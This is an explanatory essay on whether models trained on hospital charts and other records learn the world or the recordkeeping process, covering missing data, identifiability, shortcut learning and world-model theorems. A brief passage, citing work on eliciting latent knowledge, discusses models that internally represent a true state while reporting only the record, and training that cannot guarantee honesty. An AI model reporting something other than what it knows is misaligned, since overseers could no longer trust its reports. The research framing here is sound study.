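# Do models trained on records learn the world or the recordkeeping process?

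## How a record comes to exist, and what a model sees of it

Many machine-learning models learn about the world from records that people and institutions made for their own purposes. Hospitals keep charts to treat patients and bill for care, police record arrests to bring cases to court, and people write sentences for other people to read. A model can become good at predicting these records by learning about what they describe, how they are made, or some mixture of the two, and its accuracy alone often does not show which. The difference matters to a hospital that wants to use a model built at another hospital, and to AI alignment researchers who want to know what a model represents as true about the world rather than what it predicts somebody will write down.

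The *state* is what is true in the world, whether or not anyone records it, such as whether a patient has an infection. The *record* is what a person or institution wrote down or stored, such as a diagnosis code, a test order, an arrest, an image file or a sentence. The *recordkeeping process* is the set of decisions, rules, schedules and equipment that determine what enters the record, when, and in what form. Hospitals are a good first example because their systems timestamp almost everything and a patient's body exists independently of the chart.

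### One infection, from first symptom to bill

A hypothetical 70-year-old man is recovering from a hip operation when his urinary infection spreads to his blood on a Monday afternoon. The database does not yet reflect this change in his state. By eight in the evening he is shivering, but he thinks the window is making him cold and does not ring for the nurse.

At 10 p.m. the nurse makes her regular round and records a temperature of 38.6 °C and a pulse of 108. The fever is part of the patient's state, but the time of the entry depends on the ward's schedule. If the round had been at midnight, she would have recorded the same fever two hours later.

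She fetches the doctor on duty, who examines him and suspects an infection. Most databases have no field for a suspicion, but they do record the tests the doctor orders in response. At 22:40, the doctor orders a white blood cell count, a lactate measurement (lactate tends to rise when the body is under severe strain) and blood cultures, in which a laboratory incubates blood to see whether bacteria grow. These orders are *clinician-initiated data*, entries that exist because a clinician chose to act. The logs that researchers build from hospital systems also leave out the suspicion. *Comparative Process Mining for Identifying the Critical Activities in Sepsis Trajectories* (2025), a paper on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, describes such a log as a sequence of actions, with the time, the person who acted and the patient.

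At 23:30 the white cell count comes back at 15 thousand cells per microlitre. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, put the normal range at roughly 4 to 10 thousand. This count is as close as the chart comes to the patient's actual state, but it exists only because someone ordered the test. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, explain the distinction using lactate. A patient's blood contains some level of lactate whether or not anyone tests it, but the recorded value comes from an event with a specimen, an assay and a time stamp. If nobody drew the patient's blood, that event never happened, and the recorded value is "structurally undefined" rather than lost or hidden.

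Blood cultures take days, so the doctor starts antibiotics at once. From then on, the record describes a patient whose condition is also being changed by treatment. Tuesday's white cell count depends on the bacteria, the drug, and someone's decision to repeat the test. On Tuesday morning a colleague writes "probable sepsis, urinary source" in the notes, recording both a belief and its uncertainty. On Wednesday the laboratory reports bacteria in Monday's blood. Depending on the system, that result may carry Monday's collection time, Wednesday's reporting time, or both. On Thursday another doctor copies the earlier note forward, including the word "probable", although the culture result had settled the question the day before.

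The man goes home on Saturday. A coder then reads the notes and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnoses. Researchers rely heavily on these codes, but hospitals produce so many of them because of billing. *The Role of Electronic Health Records in Advancing Genomic Medicine* reports that Medicare, the US public insurer, was instrumental in requiring diagnoses and procedures in machine-readable form. The sepsis code applies to the whole stay, not specifically to Monday afternoon. Agniel and colleagues likewise warn that the date beside a diabetes code is the day a physician made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began. They add that the code for a visit may reflect reimbursement policy more than the reason the patient came.

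A second man with the same infection is on another ward, where the doctor prescribes antibiotics straight away and orders no cultures. His chart ends with a code for a urinary infection and nothing about his blood. A third man has a fever from a drug reaction. His doctor orders the full set of tests and writes "possible sepsis", and the sepsis code ends up on the bill even though his cultures stay sterile. A later search of the database for sepsis will find the first and third men but miss the second.

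### The healthcare process model

George Hripcsak and David Albers, informatics researchers at Columbia University, described this situation in general terms in a 2013 review. In their *healthcare process model*, the record measures the patient's state indirectly, through a recording process. Shaywitz (2020), in *Why Learning From Electronic Health Records Is So Appealing*, quotes their conclusion that the electronic record reflects "the recording process inherent in healthcare with noise and feedback loops". The patient's state, staffing, habit, money and law all influence what clinicians do, and their actions create the record. The feedback loops arise because clinicians also act on what they read in the record. For example, one high result leads to a repeat test, a drug and closer monitoring, each of which adds entries and may change the patient's state.

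Hripcsak and Albers argued that many errors in records are systematic, because billing requirements and the fear of lawsuits push entries in particular directions. More data would average out random errors, but not these. In one database they describe, the notes of 2% of patients who were missing an eye contained doctors' abbreviation for a normal examination of both pupils. The most likely explanation is that doctors wrote it by reflex or copied the phrase.

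The recordkeeping process can also change when the disease does not. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new depression-related diagnoses, and other work in which organisations reported patients' falls inconsistently. A jump in recorded depression could therefore come from more depression, more screening, or both. *Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data* makes the general point that staff collect the data to provide care, so the data represent observations of the patient and actions on the patient rather than the patient themselves.

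### Older arguments about official records

Sociologists had worked on the same problem with crime figures half a century earlier. Kitsuse and Cicourel (1963), in *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics*, separated the processes that produce behaviour from those that produce rates of behaviour. Robert Merton had already criticised official statistics on technical grounds, such as accumulated error and the measurement of the wrong variables. Kitsuse and Cicourel thought the more basic problem was that definitions of deviance differed. They proposed treating a crime rate as an index of organisational processes and studying how officials classify and handle people in practice. According to the encyclopedia entry *ethnostatistics*, Jack Douglas did the same in 1967 for suicide figures, which Émile Durkheim had used as evidence about suicide itself.

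According to the encyclopedia article *Crime Rates*, whether an incident is counted as a crime depends on several decisions, including whether the people involved call the police and whether the police conclude that a crime occurred. Suppose 100 assaults take place in a town, victims report half of them, and the police record 60% of the reports as crimes. The official count is 30. If a new telephone line raises reporting to 80%, the count rises by 60% to 48, even though the number of assaults hasn't changed. Kitsuse and Cicourel's proposal explains the 48 well, but it replaces the question of how many assaults happened with a different one. The police files alone don't provide a way to get from 48 back to 100.

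In *"Good" Organizational Reasons for "Bad" Clinic Records*, Harold Garfinkel (1967) describes how he and Egon Bittner tried to use a psychiatric outpatient clinic's folders to learn how it selected patients for treatment. The folders were full of gaps, and after a first attempt failed, they had to use sociology graduates as coders and let them draw inferences. Garfinkel thought the staff had good reasons for keeping incomplete records. Filling in forms took time from patients, and the benefit went to some unknown future researcher. Staff wrote for colleagues who already knew the clinic, and to be able to show later, if challenged, that they had dealt properly with the patient. The records served those purposes well. But the coders could fill the gaps only by drawing on knowledge of how clinics work, which was part of what Garfinkel and Bittner had hoped to learn from the folders.

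When charts moved onto computers, van der Lei (1991) argued in *Use and Abuse of Computer-Stored Medical Records* for a strict rule that data should be used only for the purpose for which they were collected. Taken literally, the rule would forbid nearly every model trained on hospital charts, since hospital staff don't collect the data to train models. Agniel and colleagues take a much more permissive view. They argue that the effects of healthcare processes are a signal in their own right, not noise or a defect in the data. In records from two Boston hospitals, they found that the timing of test orders often predicted survival better than the results did. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because traces of the recordkeeping process can improve a forecast and, in the same dataset, mislead anyone who treats them as facts about the body.

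### Where the process enters a model

In *supervised prediction*, a model is trained on many past cases, each with inputs and a known answer called the *label*, and learns to predict the label from the inputs. A hospital might use everything in the chart up to midnight on the second day as the input, and whether the patient has a sepsis code at discharge as the label. Midnight is then the *prediction time*, when the model must give its answer, and only what staff had recorded before then is a legitimate input. The recordkeeping process can affect such a model through its inputs, its labels and the selection of cases.

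Orders and their times are the inputs that most obviously reflect the recordkeeping process, but a column containing only measurements can reflect it too. Shahin and colleagues show how with four patients. Two have lactate results, 4.2 and 1.1 millimoles per litre, and the other two had no test. Software usually requires a number in every row, so an analyst fills the gaps with an impossible value such as −1. The column is still labelled "lactate", but it now also records exactly which patients the doctors chose to test. If doctors test the patients who worry them, the presence or absence of a result also carries information about the patient's state, which is called *informative missingness*.

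Labels raise a harder problem, because the label defines what counts as a correct prediction. *Developing a phenotype risk score for tic disorders* cautions that a missing diagnosis code doesn't necessarily mean the patient lacks the disease, since the patient may have received care elsewhere or the hospital may have miscoded the visit. Shaywitz describes how the 4CE consortium of nearly a hundred hospitals in five countries tried in 2020 to identify patients severely ill with COVID-19. Even admission to intensive care was hard to extract, because hospitals had turned ordinary wards into makeshift intensive care units, the systems often failed to register transfers, and billing codes missed many of the stays. The researchers had to infer severity from codes for drugs, diagnoses and procedures, combined with orders for laboratory tests. Such a label is a *proxy outcome*, a recorded quantity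 that stands in for the one that matters, and this one consists partly of clinicians' decisions.

Patients are selected before training starts. A hospital's database includes only people who came to the hospital, and researchers usually narrow the group further. The study of tic disorders limited its comparison patients to people with five diagnosis codes on separate days over three consecutive years. The researchers had a sound reason, since they wanted people who received most of their care at that one medical centre, but the rule also excludes anyone who is hardly ever ill. *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* (Weber, Adams and colleagues, 2017) examined this kind of filter in general. A single site may lack part of a patient's history because the patient also went elsewhere. The natural remedy is to keep only patients whose data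 look complete, but this introduces a bias of its own.

### Test sets and AUROC

A model can memorise its examples, so researchers train it on one set of cases, the *training set*, and measure its performance on a separate one, the *test set*. Yu (2015) describes this routine for algorithms that identify a disease from charts. Researchers label a subset of patients, develop the algorithm on one part of that subset and evaluate it on the rest. This guards against memorising but not against learning the hospital's habits, because both parts normally come from the same hospital.

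The usual measure of a model's performance is the *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For a small test set, one can calculate it by counting the positive-negative pairs that the model ranks correctly. The table lists five invented patients, the model's score for each, and whether each has a sepsis code. The last two columns show two possible versions of who actually had sepsis, either of which could have led to the same codes.

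| Patient | Model's score | Sepsis code | Sepsis, first version | Sepsis, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | yes | no |
| B | 0.6 | no | yes | no |
| C | 0.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| D | 0.3 | no | no | no |
| E | 0.1 | no | no | no |
| **AUROC** | | **0.83** | **1.0** | **0.5** |

According to the codes, A and C are positive and B, D and E are negative, which makes six positive-negative pairs. A outscores all three negatives, and C outscores D and E but not B. The model therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, which gives 0.83. (A tie would count as half.) A researcher who has only the codes gets 0.83 under both versions of the facts. In the first version, B had sepsis that nobody coded, and the model ranks every sick patient above every healthy one. In the second, A was coded for suspected sepsis but didn't have it, and the model does no better than chance.

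A good AUROC can also come from features that will not stay predictive or that the model should never have had. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when the recordkeeping process changes. For example, a night-time order for blood cultures might become less predictive if the hospital began to require cultures for every fever after surgery. *Label leakage* is the use of inputs that reveal the label because staff recorded them after the outcome occurred or was suspected. This happens when a model meant to predict sepsis receives the order for the antibiotics that treat it.

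## Theory: what fitting records can and cannot reveal about the world

Training a model to output probabilities requires a rule for scoring them. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Squared error is one example. Suppose 20% of patients with identical charts later receive a sepsis code, and a model gives each of them a probability *q* of receiving it. The model's average squared error is 0.2(1 − *q*)² + 0.8*q*², which is smallest when *q* is 0.2. The logarithmic penalty used to train most neural networks is also proper.

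Given enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore pushes the output toward the probability of the record given the inputs. That probability is related to the state as follows:

P(record | inputs) = P(state | inputs) × P(record | state, inputs) + P(no state | inputs) × P(record | no state, inputs)

The first product covers true cases that were recorded, and the second covers false entries. The probability of the record equals the probability of the state only if staff record every case and make no false entries, or if missed cases and false entries happen to cancel out for every combination of inputs. Suppose 40% of the patients with a certain chart have an infection, and staff record half of those infections and make no false entries. A model then scores best by predicting 20%. Its average squared error would be 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a model that predicted the true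 infection rate of 40%.

Missed cases do less damage if staff miss the same fraction of them whatever the chart looks like. If they always miss half, for example, every predicted probability is halved, but the patients stay in the same order of risk. The order can change if the fraction varies. A patient with a 40% risk of infection on a ward that codes half its infections gets a score of 20%, which is below the 30% given to a patient with a 30% risk on a ward that codes them all.

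### Two districts with the same recorded rate

In district A, 10% of people are ill, and a health worker's visit detects half of the ill. In district B, 5% are ill, and a visit detects all of them. Nobody healthy gets a diagnosis. After one visit to each person, both districts have a recorded illness rate of 5%.

More records of this kind would give a more precise estimate of the 5%, but they would never distinguish the two districts. The recorded rate is the share of people who are ill multiplied by the chance of detection, and many pairs of numbers multiply to 5%. For example, everyone could be ill, with one in twenty cases detected. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine it, and neither the illness rate nor the detection rate is identifiable here. A model trained on these records would output 5% for both districts and could not improve its score.

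Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, give a real example. Clinicians diagnose only about 25% of true cases of intimate partner violence by one estimate, and the fraction varies between racial groups. An analyst who has only the diagnoses cannot tell a rare condition from an underreported one. According to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), the analyst has to assume something about how cases come to be labelled, the underlying population, or both.

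A second visit helps, if it is independent of the first. In district A, both visits detect a quarter of the ill, which is 2.5% of the population, and exactly one visit detects half of the ill, which is 5%. In district B, both visits detect 5% of the population, and nobody is detected only once. Now the districts look different, and simple algebra recovers what is going on in each. Let *t* be the share of people detected twice and *o* the share detected once. Then:

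detection = 2*t* / (2*t* + *o*)  and  illness = (2*t* + *o*)² / 4*t*

For district A this gives a detection rate of 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%, and an illness rate of 0.01 / 0.10, or 10%. For district B it gives 100% and 5%.

### The occupancy model

Ecologists use this method to count the places where a species lives. *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) uses ψ for the share of occupied sites and *p* for the chance of detecting the species on a visit to an occupied site. If observers visit a site five times and never find the species, either it was there and they missed it every time, or it was absent. If *p* is constant, the probability of that history is ψ(1 − *p*)⁵ + (1 − ψ). Multiplying the probabilities of all the sites' histories gives the likelihood of the whole dataset, and the estimates are the values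 of ψ and *p* that make it largest.

They tried the method on wetlands in Maryland, where volunteers went out after sundown and listened for frog and toad calls for three minutes. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%. The model estimated that the toads were present at 49% of sites, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. For a small frog called the spring peeper, the correction was only from 83% to 85%, because the volunteers had rarely missed it.

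The model depends on several assumptions:

- The state does not change between visits.
- Observers never record a species that is absent.
- Detection at one site is independent of detection at others, and repeated visits to an occupied site are independent of each other.
- The chance of detection is the same at every occupied site, or varies only with things the observers measured, such as temperature.

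Even when all of this holds, small samples can produce poor estimates. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues with 20 to 60 sites, two visits gave reasonable estimates only when the chance of detection was at least 0.5. Below that, the estimate of ψ sometimes reached 1, because the data contained too little information to distinguish empty sites from occupied sites where observers had detected nothing.

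### Why a first diagnosis breaks the assumptions

A volunteer at a pond doesn't usually change whether the toads are there or whether the next volunteer hears them. In medicine, a first diagnosis can change both the patient's condition and the next doctor's diagnosis. Treatment may cure the patient between visits. The next doctor also reads the first diagnosis in the chart, so the second detection is not independent. If the first diagnosis was wrong, later staff may copy it, and two false entries then look like strong confirmation.

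The table shows the results of applying the two-visit formula to different versions of the districts. In the third row, the second doctor copies any existing diagnosis and detects half of the remaining cases. In the fourth, visits are independent, but half of the ill are obvious cases with a 90% chance of detection and half are subtle cases with a 10% chance.

| Situation | True illness | Detected twice | Detected once | Estimated illness |
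|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A, independent visits | 10% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 10% |
| District B, independent visits | 5% | 5.0% | 0% | 5% |
| District A, diagnoses copied forward | 10% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.8% |
| District A, obvious and subtle cases | 10% | 4.1% | 1.8% | 6.1% |

Both errors make detection look more reliable than it is and illness look rarer. An analyst who knew about the copying could fix the third row by counting only first diagnoses. These fall by half, from 5% at the first visit to 2.5% at the second, which implies the correct detection rate. But this works only if a doctor who reads "nothing found" looks as hard as the first doctor did, and if patients come back whether or not they are ill. The fourth row is harder to fix because the counts don't show that there are two kinds of case. This problem is probably also common. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note in *Beyond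 the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that labelled positives may be the ones that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

Ecologists have relaxed some of the assumptions. *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* extends the model to populations that appear and disappear, and *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller et al., 2011) accounts for false detections. These extensions need additional structure or data that ordinary hospital charts aren't designed to provide.

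Shanmugam and Pierson estimate only how common an illness is in one group relative to another. They assume that there are no false diagnoses, that clinicians detect the same fraction of true cases throughout a group, and that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to be ill in every group. Suppose that districts A and B have the same recorded rate of diagnosis, but people with the same symptoms are diagnosed half as often in A as in B. Under these assumptions, clinicians in A must detect half as large a share of cases, so the illness is twice as common there. The absolute rates remain unknown, since 20% in A and 10% in B would fit the records as well as 10% and 5%. The assumptions are strong, and the tests the two researchers propose can expose only some violations.

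### Missing at random

The same problem arises with measurements that nobody took. Donald Rubin's *Inference and missing data* (1976) gave the standard condition for dealing with them. Values are *missing at random* if, given the recorded data, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value. The name is misleading because the gaps can follow a strong pattern, as long as the recorded data account for it.

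Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. The 200 with a fever have an average lactate of 3.0 millimoles per litre, and the other 800 have an average of 1.0, so the overall average is 1.4. Doctors test 80% of the feverish patients and 20% of the rest, choosing at random within each group. That makes 160 tests in each group, and the average result is 2.0, which is too high. But the chart contains everyone's temperature, so an analyst can weight the two groups by their real sizes and recover the true average of 1.4.

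Suppose instead that the doctors test the same numbers of patients but choose those who look unwell, and nobody writes down how they look. Tested patients with a fever might average 3.3 and those without one 1.8. The same weighting now gives 2.1. The values are no longer missing at random, because patients with the same recorded temperature have different chances of being tested depending on how ill they are. Nobody can detect this from the chart, because that would require the results of the patients who weren't tested.

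In both versions, a missing test is informative about lactate. With the lottery, it adds nothing once the temperature is known. When doctors go by appearance, it adds information found nowhere else in the chart, and a model will predict future entries better by using it. A failure of Rubin's condition can therefore improve a forecast of the record while ruining an estimate of the state. Diagnoses fail the condition almost by definition. In district A, whether a visit establishes a person's status depends on whether that person is ill.

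### Predicting, representing and reporting

People who ask whether a model has "learned the world" may be asking any of three questions:

- Does the model predict the record?
- Does it represent the state internally?
- Does its output report the state?

An example adapted from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between predicting a record, representing the state of the world and reporting that state. A model receives weather reports from a station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If the model's task is to predict the station's next report, "no wind" is the right answer even in a storm. The model may still infer from the temperature and rainfall that a storm is likely, since a storm also affects those readings. In that case it predicts the record and represents the state, but reports only the record.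 If the other readings carried no information about wind, the model could predict the next report perfectly without representing anything about the actual wind.

Experiments can partly answer whether a model represents the state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on sequences of symbols from small artificial processes. Each process moved between hidden states and emitted a symbol at every step, and the model's only task was to predict the next symbol. An ideal predictor would keep a running probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. The researchers calculated those probabilities and used linear regression to recover them from the network's internal activations, even for a process with three hidden states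 whose ideal probabilities form an intricate fractal when plotted.

In another process, many situations called for the same prediction of the next symbol but different predictions further ahead. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal probabilities (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in the next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions it did not need to predict the next symbol. This is good evidence that training on a record can produce a representation of what produced it, though the processes were tiny and the models saw unlimited clean data.

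Hospital charts, however, depend on the staff as well as the patient. An ideal predictor of entries would track the chance that a patient has an infection, the chance that a doctor suspects one, and the hour of the next ward round. The kind of record also matters. In the example of the two districts, a model trained on single visits has no reason to distinguish A from B. It does have a reason if it must predict the second visit from the first, because a detected person has a 50% chance of a second detection in A and a 100% chance in B. But it could store this difference as how reliably diagnoses recur in each district, without representing how many people are ill.

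Training a model to report honestly raises a further difficulty. Friedl and colleagues call a variable *latent* if the people questioning the model cannot observe it directly. Feedback during training cannot depend directly on such a variable. They prove that feedback-based training cannot guarantee an honest model if the training depends only on the model's behaviour, even when all the feedback is correct.

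### When good performance requires a model of the world

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a version of the claim that sufficiently capable models must learn how the world works. They show that if an agent makes good decisions after a large range of changes to its environment, one could reconstruct a *causal model* of that environment from the agent's decisions alone. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so that one can calculate what would happen if something changed.

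A bet on whether a random person is ill shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose an outside event makes each person ill with probability *q*, whatever their previous health, and the agent knows *q*. In district A the share of people who are ill becomes *q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), so a good agent switches its bet from "healthy" to "ill" when *q* passes 44%. In district B it switches at 47%. Anyone who sees where the agent switches can calculate how common illness was before the event. The proof applies the same idea to many mixtures of changes and recovers the whole network of causes.

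The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must do well under changes to every variable in the environment and under random mixtures of those changes. It knows which change has occurred, which makes its task easier and the theorem stronger. Its decision must not affect the variables that determine its payoff, so the proof covers predicting an illness but not treating one. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments. The reconstruction includes only the causes of the payoff. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links.

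A model that predicts records is scored on the record, which depends on both the illness and the recordkeeping process. If detection rose to 100% everywhere, the recorded rate would double to 10% in district A and stay at 5% in B. A model that predicted both rates correctly would have to contain different information about the two districts, which it could not have learned from single-visit records. Richens and Everitt make the general point that a model cannot learn causal structure that its training data do not identify. Their theorem describes what a robust agent must have learned, but it does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent.

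*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to agents that act. It shows that an agent able to achieve many multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, and that longer goals require more accurate predictions. If an agent only has to succeed at its next step, its choices can be optimal without containing any information about how the environment changes. These results assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, whereas a hospital chart shows only part of a patient's condition.

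*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops that assumption and requires good performance only on average, where the earlier theorems required it in every case. An agent that does well at betting on future observations must then keep track of any difference in its past observations that would confidently reverse a bet. The result doesn't extend to the environment's hidden workings, because different workings can produce identical observations. In a hospital database, future observations are later entries, so the result supports the claim that a good model must learn about patients, but only to the extent that their condition shows up in those entries.

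### Why narrow training rewards the easier feature

Research on shortcuts instead examines what models learn from ordinary training. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify them by location rather than appearance.

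The training images gave no reason to prefer shape over position, because both rules classified every image correctly. So did counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set drawn from the same source could not distinguish between the rules either. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) similarly argues that training on next-word prediction gives the same corrections to a language model that has learned a correlation as to one that has learned the effect of an intervention.

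When several rules fit, the training method determines which one the model learns, often the simplest. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual logarithmic penalty encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. Like the star's position, a column in a chart that shows whether a doctor ordered a test may be much simpler to use than the combination of pulse, temperature and blood results that worried the doctor.

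In a linear model, a less reliable feature can dominate early learning if its signal is strong enough. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes a model with a core feature that always matches the label and a shortcut that matches it with probability α. Each feature has a strength, which is roughly the size of its signal in the input. The shortcut dominates early learning if its strength multiplied by (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the core feature. A shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time therefore dominates if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature.

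*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises work by Shah and colleagues in which neural networks relied on simple features even when complex ones were more predictive. It also describes *gradient starvation*, in which a strong feature reduces a network's response to the others. Once the network gets most cases right with one feature, it has few errors left from which to learn other features.

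*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small neural network under standard training can learn a shortcut instead of the real rule. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in most cases. The network learns the shortcut first, which suppresses learning of the real rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the shortcut works and 0% on the exceptions, even when there is enough data to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent.

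The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. The two researchers have preliminary evidence that when exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, the network keeps the shortcut but eventually also learns the real rule, in a separate group of neurons. So a few patients whose tests and condition don't go together may greatly change what a model learns.

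Researchers disagree about where the preference for simplicity comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes findings that untrained networks with random weights already have it, which would make it a property of their design. The training algorithm matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that networks trained with standard gradient descent performed better than those trained with a newer algorithm, Muon, when a misleading pixel was faint, and worse when it was bright. Those trained with gradient descent mostly learned whichever feature was dominant, while those trained with Muon learned both together.

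More data helps, up to a point. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus the extra bits needed for each case because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and 0.1 extra bits per case, while a rule based on the patient's condition takes 500 bits and 0.02 extra bits per case. The shortcut gives the shorter description below 5,000 cases, and the better rule does above that.

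But the best predictor of the training labels may be a third rule, which identifies where each case came from and adjusts its answer to local habits. If that rule takes 2,500 bits to describe and no excess bits to encode the labels, it becomes the rule with the shortest total description at 100,000 cases. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours, which were an easy shortcut, and watermarks, which were a complicated clue to each image's source. As the training set grew, networks moved from colour to the shape of the digit in one set of experiments, and from shape to watermarks in another. Across the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

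Real charts don't divide so neatly into separate features, and Marty and colleagues say their theory does not yet cover features that are each partly predictive. Still, the theory suggests that training on a very large collection of records could make a model more dependent on the recordkeeping process. A model trained on a few thousand charts might use a test order as a crude sign of illness, while one trained on millions from many hospitals could learn to recognise each hospital from its charts and predict what that hospital's staff would write. The second model would have no comparable knowledge of a hospital it had never seen.

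## Hospital data: do orders predict as well as measurements?

Hospital databases record both what clinicians did and measurements of patients, so researchers can train models on each kind of data separately and compare them. If a model trained only on test orders predicts deaths about as well as one trained on the results, the orders must contain a lot of predictive information. It is harder to tell whether a model given the whole record uses the orders to make its predictions.

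### The time of a test against its result

Agniel and colleagues made this comparison for 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. They examined how well each of 272 kinds of laboratory test predicted whether the patient would be alive in July 2009. This outcome is itself a record, because the hospitals learned of most deaths by matching patients' details to a Social Security file, and an error in those details could hide a death.

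The first analysis used only whether each test was ordered, not its result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, the presence of an order was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. They were less likely to die for the other 22, which included the cholesterol and prostate tests that the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. What an order implies about a patient therefore depends on why doctors order that test.

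The white blood cell count shows how strong the effect can be. Overall, as one would expect, patients with a normal count survived more often (94.3%) than those with a low count (86.7%) or a high one (87.9%). But the timing of the test could cancel or reverse this pattern, as the survival rates below show.

| Normal result | Survival | Abnormal result | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
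| Test at 4 a.m. | 85.4% | Test at 4 p.m. | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Test on a Sunday | 87.8% | Test on a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless something worries them. Early-morning tests are also much more common among inpatients than outpatients. Adjusting for this weakened the link between the hour of a test and survival but did not eliminate it.

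Agniel and colleagues compared timing with results more systematically by fitting two simple models for each kind of test. One used the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. The other used the hour and the day of the week. If a patient had taken the same test before, both models also used the corresponding details of the earlier test, and the timing model used the number of hours between the two. There were enough of these pairs to study 210 kinds of test. For 174 of them, timing, results or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted better than results for 118 of those 174 (68%).

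The 68% figure depends heavily on having pairs of tests, because the time between the two tests was so informative. It was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, while the result was the best for 56. With only one test per patient, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour of the day for 104. This near tie is still surprising, since clinicians order blood tests for their results.

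These models were deliberately crude, each using only one kind of test. A doctor or a full-scale model would combine many results, which might predict much better than timing. Even in these models, results predicted better than timing for some tests that doctors use in emergencies, including lactate and troponin, a protein that heart muscle releases when it is damaged. For 127 of the 210 tests, a model given both timing and results did better than a model given either alone, so each added information that the other lacked. The hour of a test may also reflect some biology, because the true level of certain substances in the blood rises and falls over the day.

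### Predicting outcomes from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, asked whether a large neural network could predict well without measurements. They used an administrative database of 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. It lists what the hospitals charged for, but contains no test results, vital signs or notes. A doctor could still guess a good deal about one heart-attack patient from the first day's charges, which include two troponin tests, two blood cultures, aspirin, heparin and a room with heart monitoring.

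The network received the charges from the first calendar day, the patient's age, sex, race, marital status and insurance, and details of the admission such as whether it was an emergency. Its AUROC was 0.89 for death in the hospital, 0.71 for readmission within 30 days and 0.82 for a stay of at least a week. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared these figures with the 0.95, 0.77 and 0.86 scored by models that Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues published in 2018. Those models used full electronic records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results. According to *Behind the paper*, the research team's own account of the study, the charge data contained about 120 pieces of information per admission, while the full records contained about 217,000 per patient.

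They described the performance as close to that of the full-record models. It is close given how little data the network used, but the gap still matters. With an AUROC of 0.89 for deaths, the network ranks 11% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, more than twice the full-record model's 5%.

The comparison is also indirect, because nobody ran both models on the same patients:

- The full-record models came from two hospitals, with a version tuned to each. The charge model was a single network for all 973.
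- The full-record models had 24 hours of data. The charge model had only the rest of the calendar day, which could be 30 minutes for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m.
- To protect privacy, the charge database did not preserve the order of events within a day.

These differences probably put the charge model at a disadvantage, so a like-for-like test might show a smaller gap. But the patients differed too, and any model's AUROC would be higher in a population where deaths are easier to predict.

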